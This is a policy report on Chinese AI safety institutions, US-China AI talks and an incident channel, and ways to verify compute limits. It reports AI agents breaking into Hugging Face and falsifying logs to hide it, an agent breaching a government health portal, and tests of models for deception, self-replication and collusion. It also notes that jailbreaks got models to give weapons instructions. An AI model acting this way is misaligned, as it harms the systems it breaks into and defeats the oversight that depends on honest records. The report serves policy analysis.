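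As of June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with more than 100 full-time staff and about $68 million a year. CnAISDA's address and phone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. It did not test models, although some of its members did, and it had no apparent power over Chinese companies. Its main job was to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes.

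Its relationship with the state was unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, but outsiders could not tell which ministry provided it. The name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

The association's stated aims are close to those of the IDAIS scientists. A document it shared in Paris called for early warnings about AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for ways to curb the spread of dangerous models. As a network without money, the association can do little about either. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to have a place in international discussions. Still, it gave a small group of worried experts a recognised platform. In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on safety at China's annual World AI Conference. Concordia AI reported that the head of a major state-affiliated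 think tank warned there that people might use AI to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

### What Chinese researchers test

That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports tests of 18 models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Five of these areas correspond to red lines that the IDAIS scientists had proposed in Beijing a year earlier. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, ran the biological and chemical tests.

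The researchers used two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. A model below both is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with ordinary monitoring. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or use. To decide what counts as dangerous, the researchers considered where people would use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make that harm possible.

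No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

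The biological result is hard to interpret, because a model that answers expert questions well may still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. The researchers said they would need more detailed work to be sure. The green results are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't give it the right tools or instructions. The laboratory that ran the tests also builds models, so it is not fully independent. The results date from July 2025. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year later, so the reassuring result on cyberattacks is very weak evidence about current models.

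Chinese researchers are publishing much more on AI safety than they used to. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Its 2026 report, cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, found that monthly output rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a podcast host's visit, puts the total at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. If these figures use the same definition, output in June 2025 was between 30 and 40 papers.

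A count of papers doesn't measure their quality. All AI research in China has been growing quickly, so safety's share of it may have risen by much less than 60%. But the papers often address the right subjects. Zeng's institute, for example, produced a set of tests for frontier risks, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). American researchers can now fairly easily find Chinese colleagues to talk to about deception or self-replication.

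### What the companies disclose

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. Far fewer publish the results of safety tests. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading developers had published any with a model release in the previous year.

SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, reached a much lower figure. It examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results available at launch.

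The two findings are compatible because Concordia gives a company full credit for publishing results for a single model, while SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model as a separate release. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that SemiAnalysis did not credit smaller versions with results for the main model, and that its sample included 116 research models. The 3.6% figure therefore makes the companies look worse than they probably are. Neither count covers tests that companies keep private. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models.

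A narrower but more worrying finding from SemiAnalysis is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous abilities that covered all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

Some safeguards have also been poor. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how researchers got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give accurate instructions for making anthrax and explosives. This took about five minutes, using a trick that people had tried on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after one such request. The Chinese models were from 2025, and companies may have improved their safeguards since, but older open models remain in circulation.

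There are some signs that Chinese companies are doing more than signing pledges. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber use of Kimi. A staged release can lose a company some early users, which makes it better evidence of concern than a signature on a pledge. In November, Concordia AI and Z.AI also published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of open models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in showing that developers can release such models safely, but it also knows better than most what precautions a company would accept.

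Foreigners might never hear about a serious accident at a Chinese company. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents. Z.AI kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

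Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also looked at what Chinese companies admit in their technical papers. Some companies describe agents that exploited network access they already had or crashed internal systems. None reports an agent escaping from a properly secured test environment or causing an incident in someone else's systems. Either this has not happened in China or nobody has published it.

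### The official line

Xi Jinping set out the government's position in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, the official English version). In his next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years.

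The day before, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, had signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). China had proposed the organization a year earlier, and it will be based in Shanghai. Xi described it as a way to meet the needs of developing countries. Judging by his speech, it will do more to spread AI than to restrain it, and it will probably increase China's influence whether or not it makes anyone safer.

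The foreign ministry gave two rather different answers when American AI executives called for a slowdown that September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported that on 14 September the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, complained of "vicious competition" and fearmongering. A day later, Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quoted him as saying that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find a solution alone. In Xinhua's reports, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

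Guo also mentioned a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee prepared under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework warns that models might acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them and hide what they can do. Western safety researchers would recognise these concerns. But SemiAnalysis points out that the framework places no compulsory duties on developers based on what their models can do. China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users.

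Other official measures follow the same pattern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision to the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI that created no legal requirements. A standards body published 90 pages on AI agents, mapping 11 threats and proposing eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says that one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. An official who agrees could sincerely mention loss of control in a speech and still refuse to delay any model because of it.

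This may be changing. On 29 June 2026, China's cabinet, in a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang, called for better systems of AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controlling which models companies may release. So far, at least some of the testing has been optional. For example, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how a research academy under the industry ministry invited companies to register for its evaluations.

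Compulsory tests might not cover catastrophic risk. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials often use it to include political security. Singer and colleagues note that the safety evaluations required under China's 2023 rules on generative AI focused mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC), cites research showing that political requirements have become more common in China's technical standards for AI. Concordia AI, however, thinks the spread of AI agents has shifted officials' concern from AI systems' outputs to their actions.

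### The fear of containment

Xi's complaint about national security is aimed at US controls on AI chips. When Washington tightened those controls in January 2025, Guo accused it of stretching the concept of national security and misusing export controls to suppress China, according to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. Before the AI talks of 2026, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks might become another way to contain China's technological rise.

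This suspicion is useful to Beijing, but it has some basis, since some Americans who want safety talks also want to keep China behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing has an obvious question about American offers to cooperate. If the United States restricts China's access to advanced computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" (*Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

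A Chinese official who rejects a safety proposal may therefore believe in the danger but object to how the burden of reducing it is divided. Strict limits on open models, for example, would affect Chinese companies more than American ones. Beijing's reaction to a measure that burdened both countries about equally would be much better evidence of how worried it is.

### How independent a Chinese adviser can be

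Academics are among the main sources of policy ideas in China and often advise senior leaders. They lack the independence that American professors usually have. University presidents are generally party officials, and research priorities follow national aims. Research and policy roles can also overlap closely. Zeng, for example, directs a safety institute in Beijing and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and *ForesightSafety Bench* lists him with five affiliations.

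There are few alternatives to working with the state. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety groups in China have almost no money, even though the country has 539 billionaires. The law requires charities to work under the party's leadership, and Beijing wants private donors to support services it approves of rather than set their own agenda. A graduate who worries about AI has a choice between a handful of jobs and an underfunded PhD place.

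These experts can still disagree with official priorities, within limits. Yao's warning about elimination was far more alarming than anything in Xi's speech, and he gave it at a major conference in Shanghai. Experts can also influence the state. In 2021 a committee chaired by Xue wrote in its ethical norms for the science ministry that AI should always remain under human control. Xi used almost the same words five years later. Xue was clearly not repeating Xi's speech, but the resemblance doesn't prove that he persuaded anyone, because officials often reuse one another's phrases.

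An expert is harder to judge when their view happens to suit the government. When Fu announced CnAISDA, she defended open models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, arguing that transparency makes problems easier to find. Many Western researchers agree, but this position also best serves Chinese companies, and a foreign reader can't tell from the article alone whether the safety argument or the companies' interests mattered more to her.

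Foreign colleagues can probably best judge whether a Chinese expert's concern is sincere by looking at what the expert said in Chinese, to a Chinese audience, before the official line made it convenient. Silence is much less informative, because criticizing the government can be risky. Officials may also read or hear about whatever foreign scientists discuss with their Chinese colleagues. Informing officials is partly the purpose of such meetings, as it was at Pugwash, but the possibility is a good reason not to share unpublished work that would make models more capable. American researchers also need to check the law, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the US Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it.

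### Sincere concern or cheap talk

The case for sincerity is strongest for the scientists, several of whom warned of catastrophe before the government showed much interest. The government also has selfish reasons to be concerned. The Communist Party wants to control what chatbots say, so it is unlikely to welcome an AI system that nobody could control, and an accident at a Chinese company would hurt people in China first.

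The argument that the Chinese government's statements about AI risk are just talk is based on what it has not done. It has imposed no duties on developers based on their models' dangerous abilities, and its AI safety association had no visible budget in 2025. Meanwhile, its international initiatives win it friends while requiring little of it. The US government would not do especially well by the same standard, since its own review of new models is at least nominally voluntary.

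The Chinese government probably wants to keep AI under control, but it has not yet shown that it would accept a large economic loss to prevent a catastrophe. Some future actions would be good evidence that it would, although each could have another explanation.

| What to look for | Why it would be costly | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator delays a model because of its dangerous abilities | The company loses customers to its rivals | The state wants those abilities for itself |
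| Compulsory tests cover cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control | Every developer has to spend time on them | The tests are easy to pass |
| CnAISDA gets staff, money and access to unreleased models | Companies have to reveal their secrets | Officials want to know those secrets |
| A company discloses a serious accident that foreigners had missed | It loses sales and embarrasses the government | Someone was about to reveal it anyway |
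| A developer keeps a model's weights private after a failed safety test | It gives up users and influence abroad | A closed model earns more money |

Beijing's statements about AI safety would seem more likely to be insincere if it introduced compulsory tests that covered only political content, or if it discussed safety only when it could also discuss chips. A lack of visible action is harder to interpret, because a regulator could quietly tell a company to hold back a dangerous model and neither would have to tell anyone abroad. American officials might then go on believing that China had done nothing.

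## What the two governments could share, and what they have agreed

Some information would help a Chinese company prevent an accident without helping it build a stronger model. The United States could share this information even if it doubts Beijing's sincerity, but the hard part is identifying which information qualifies.

### How to tell safe exchange from harmful exchange

The most detailed guide is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They suggest asking three things about any joint work on AI safety:

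- Does it advance dangerous capabilities? It could do this by making everyone's models stronger, or by helping the rival catch up.
- Does it expose sensitive information? To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak.
- Does it open a way to do harm? One side might hide a backdoor, or secret way in, in software that the two built together. It might also misuse computers that the other had lent for research.

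The nuclear locks that the United States described to the Soviet Union seem to pass all three tests. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues apply these tests to four areas of research. They think rivals can most easily cooperate on verification and on shared protocols, which are written procedures and standards. A method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model doesn't improve the model, and protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, is riskier because people can use it for other purposes. Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, are also riskier because some of them involve secrets. The researchers don't think rivals should avoid either area altogether.

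The paper covers only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later work, so an area can do well on its tests even if cooperating there would achieve very little. Some of its authors also have a stake in the answer. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and Yoshua Bengio is a co-author. But the paper does discuss the drawbacks of the areas it favours. For instance, it says that governments often try to shape international standards to suit their own companies, and gives a Chinese example.

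A lot of exchange between American and Chinese researchers already happens without either government arranging it. China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

### Warnings, tests, training methods and weights

Bucknall and colleagues rate whole areas of research. The table extends their reasoning to four particular things that one government might send to the other, and other people might reasonably fill it in differently.

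| What one side might share | Advances dangerous capabilities? | Exposes sensitive information? | Opens a way to do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Hardly | Some, if detailed | Only if the weakness is still there |
| Evaluation methods | Sometimes | Yes, for cyber and weapons tests | Little, unless the sides test models together |
| Safety training techniques | Often | Sometimes | Little |
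| Weights of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A warning describes what went wrong, which does little to help anyone build a better model, but it can still reveal a lot. If an unreleased American model broke into a well-defended network, Beijing would learn from the warning how good that model was at hacking. If the developer hadn't yet fixed the flaw that let the model escape, a detailed warning might help a thief get in. Agreeing on what counts as an "AI incident" is safer than sharing a warning, because the two governments can do it without discussing any real incident.

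Evaluation methods vary more in how risky they are to share. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their techniques can also make it more useful. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since put that instruction into their reasoning models. Anyone who wants a model that can help make a pathogen could use a test for that ability to measure their progress. But sharing a test for false or biased answers, or the software that runs tests, gives away very little. The British government's AI Security Institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, which another country can use while keeping its test questions secret.

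Safety training techniques are the hardest to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. Developers use this technique to make models less harmful, but it also makes them more useful. A technique that made agents reliably follow orders would reduce the danger of losing control of them, but armies would want it too.

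Sharing a technique that everyone already knows doesn't help a rival. With a new technique, the leading country has to weigh the danger that sharing removes against the help it gives a rival. The three tests can't settle this because they leave out the benefit of sharing. Rendall and colleagues would probably share it, since they think no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Their argument is more persuasive for a technique that mostly prevents accidents than for one that mostly makes agents more useful.

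Handing over a closed model's weights fails every test. The recipient gets all of the model's capabilities and can train away its safeguards, and the sender can't take the weights back. The recipient also takes a risk, because the sender might have trained hidden behaviour into the model. The weights of open models are already public, so sharing them gives away nothing new.

The two governments could agree on standards for protecting model weights from theft. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to encryption, where countries developed security standards together while each kept the details of its own systems secret. Both governments want to keep weights away from terrorists, but their intelligence agencies might want the other country's weights to remain easy to steal.

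### From Geneva to the Washington summit

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, six months after the two governments agreed that they were needed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

One problem was that the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Tarun Chhabra, who later presented Anthropic's case for export controls to the Senate, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. The two sides also seem to have wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way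 to steady the whole relationship, as it had used climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialised discussion of security and technology.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as an agreement to also keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, describes a narrower agreement that covers human control over the decision itself and a prudent approach to military AI in general. A system that detects incoming missiles and recommends a response would violate the broader version but not necessarily the narrower one.

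Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the talks planned for September as the first devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Expectations were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* noted that the consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier model is.

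On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The system would let each country flag AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

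Xi's visit to Washington ended five days later with an agreement on an incident channel and a regular dialogue. The two governments published separate accounts that are very close on these points. The White House described the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both texts mention a bilateral communication channel for incidents and another exchange of views by or in November.

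The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", in a statement reproduced in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". This is mostly politeness to Trump, but the difference could cause trouble later if American officials took "SI incidents" to mean only accidents with the most advanced systems. Beijing might then report an accident with an older open model and hear nothing about similar ones in the United States.

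A more serious gap is that the White House text doesn't define an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the Chinese statement as a single page with little detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump also made clear that he did not want the talks to go much further. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up". He estimated the American lead at a year or more, longer than the seven to nine months that the published measurements suggest.

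### What Shenzhen added

Bessent described the next steps in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two countries to share "best practices" for testing new models before release and for keeping people in charge of AI. By the tests above, how safe this is depends on what he meant. Officials can fairly safely discuss protocols, such as how long a developer should test a model and who should see the results, but exchanging the actual questions used to test for knowledge of pathogens would mean sharing some of the most sensitive material there is.

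Bessent also said the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report, an Azerbaijani news agency that cited the official text. A channel that carried only these warnings would not give a country that was harmed, and noticed first, a way to ask the other government whether it knew anything. A similar case has already occurred between two companies. In July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, and several days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

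Neither country relaxed its competition before the presidents met. At the start of the week, the United States and nine partners announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The incident channel was still not working then, and the two governments had relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

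Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed that some minimum limits on AI would be good. When the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day he told journalists at the White House that super intelligence "may be too super", so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails were or when anyone would negotiate them.

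Bessent was more specific about weapons. According to his account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule, but a general could argue that it did not break the second because one drone strike is not a major action. The 2024 nuclear statement was much narrower but clearer.

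The Chinese account was more general. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is consistent with what Bessent described but does not confirm it.

聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a report from Taiwan, names officials including the American secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury, and on the Chinese side Vice Premier He Lifeng and the foreign minister. It names no one from either country's main AI testing bodies. This is normal for a political summit, but people from those bodies would have to turn a phrase like "joint guardrails" into something a company could follow.

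### How an incident warning would work

An incident channel no longer seems far-fetched, mainly because of the events of 2026. Nearly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither victim was in China, and neither victim's country suspected an act of war. An agent might next breach a more sensitive system in a less friendly country.

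Suppose an American company is testing an agent, and it escapes and gets into the control network of a Chinese power company. A warning would have to go through five steps:

1. The developer notices the escape and works out where the agent has gone. The White House's accord with leading companies commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it is voluntary.
2. The developer tells the US government. No federal law requires this, and the accord sets no deadline for it.
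3. American officials decide whether the event is serious enough to tell Beijing. The two governments have not published a threshold.
4. The officials send the message. Until the channel works, this means that one senior official has to reach another.
5. Chinese officials judge whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. The two governments have published no rules about what evidence they could ask for, or how long they should wait before responding.

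The developer might be slow at the first step. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably behind it. If the target were another country's power grid, a week would be a long time for that country not to know who was inside it.

The gap at the second step is the easiest to close, because neither government needs the other's agreement. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovene newspaper *Delo*, explains that bills to require reporting have stalled in Congress, though some states have passed their own laws. California's law generally allows 15 days for reporting, which would be far too slow here. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. The main American testing centre has a budget of only $15 million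 a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, so the government might struggle to check a company's account of an incident.

If the agent were Chinese, at least one rule would cover the second step, because Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. But several agencies share responsibility for AI, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the state planning commission, and it isn't obvious which would decide to call Washington. Delo adds that many of the people with the most technical knowledge work at research institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or logs.

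Experts disagree about the threshold for a warning. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shut down a hospital. In the power company example, Triolo's threshold would be met as soon as the developer found the agent. Chan's might not be met until the power failed, when Chinese officials would be most likely to suspect an attack. A low threshold seems better for power grids and hospitals, but for ordinary websites it could lead to a large number of messages, each revealing something about an American company's weaknesses.

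The message also needs someone to receive it. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times who would send and receive such messages. Triolo thinks each side would need technical staff to do this. A treasury secretary can telephone a vice premier, but neither can explain at short notice how to remove an AI agent from a control system. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would still have some incidents reported quickly to the two leaders, above all any that affected the control of nuclear weapons.

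Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the message, because an attacker would also say it was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If Washington would claim an accident in 90% of real accidents and 80% of real attacks, its claim should lower their estimate only to about 28%. But suppose the message also includes the passwords the agent stole and instructions for shutting it out, which Washington would supply in 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. Their estimate should then fall to about 5%.

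The details that make a warning believable may be the ones a government least wants to share. The two countries could partly solve this by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts that every warning should contain, chosen to help the victim without exposing much about the model. Bucknall and colleagues similarly write that any protocol for reporting incidents would have to specify what information goes to whom.

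Chinese experts worry about the same misunderstanding. A scholar quoted in *AI Safety in China* warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and a text published by Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) makes the same point about cyber incidents. People in both countries seem to share at least this fear, and the Cold War hotline also addressed a danger that both sides feared.

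### Whether this is close to the limit

Some people who support the talks doubt they can go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still thinks the dialogue could help each government understand the risks.

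Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is willing to talk at all partly because he is confident in the American lead, which suggests that the talks could suffer if the lead shrank. Some of Trump's officials also don't want the talks to expand. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

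Chinese experts can be just as cautious. The scholar in *AI Safety in China* called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects, such as technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and incident communication. These are close to what Bessent promised, so the two sides may at least agree on where to start.

Bishop is also sceptical, but he published a much more ambitious plan, written with the help of an AI model. Bessent and He would lead a permanent dialogue that met four times a year, preferably in Switzerland, and working groups would meet in between. Bishop would include China's army and its security ministries, because civilian regulators can't speak for the agencies that run cyber operations. This would avoid the mismatch in Geneva, though a few dozen agencies might not decide anything quickly.

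The announcement of "joint guardrails" in Shenzhen already goes beyond what McGuire expected, but nobody has said what the guardrails are, so it is weak evidence against him. The incident channel is a better test because it requires little. Neither government has to slow down or reveal how its models work, and both would benefit from avoiding a war over an accident. If they can't agree on what counts as an incident and who should answer the phone, they are unlikely to agree on anything more demanding. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

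## How compliance could be checked

An incident channel can work without either side checking the other's honesty, but a limit on AI development probably can't. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said on Fox News that, unlike during the Cold War, it would be impossible to check whether China honoured any AI commitment. With AI, he said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

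Some AI commitments would be much easier to check than others. Satellites could easily check a promise not to build a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but they wouldn't help check a promise not to try a new training method on a hundred chips. Similarly, the satellites that counted Soviet missile silos during the Cold War didn't expose Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

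### What outsiders can see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them, a lot of electricity and skilled staff, all of which outsiders can observe to some extent. The training run is much harder to observe, because from outside the building, chips used to train a banned model look the same as chips used to answer customers' questions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), splits verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country's declarations are true, including those about which models it trained and how they did on safety tests. They also have to check that the country has declared everything, both in the data centres they know about and in any they don't.

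A register of who owns each advanced chip and where it is would help with the second task. Inspectors could compare it with manufacturers' sales records to see if any chips were missing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, so nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

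Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China. China also makes its own chips, so a complete register would require inspectors in Chinese factories. The register would reveal how much computing power each company and army was buying, which is sensitive but much less so than a model's code. There is no international register of chips, although the sales records exist.

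Satellites can detect a large data centre without the host government's permission, using its cooling equipment, waste heat and transmission lines, but they reveal little beyond its size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they are reliable above about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may fail below that. A government could try to hide a larger site inside an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, which use similar amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit those as well. Burying the power lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding data centres underwater, which researchers had suggested without seriously studying whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them.

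On-site inspection provides more detail, because inspectors can see what a data centre is, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Nuclear inspectors fill such gaps with equipment. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

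*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes visits as an established but invasive way to check that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. An inspector may also learn how a rival designs its data centres. Video inspection is invasive mainly during setup. A cheater could move chips before a visit, or wait until the inspectors left and then start a banned run on the chips they had just counted.

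### Checking what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of equipment that could detect a banned run on known chips. Security features inside a chip could log its work, taps on network cables could record the data that chips exchange, and power meters and other sensors could show how heavily the chips were being used.

Suppose a developer declares that a data centre spent March training a permitted model. The developer keeps a sealed record of the code, the data and the model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors choose one interval at random, repeat that part of the training on a small computing cluster that both governments trust, and check that they get the same weights. They also use the data centre's power readings to estimate how much computation its chips did in March. If the chips did much more than the declared training needed, they were probably doing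 something else as well.

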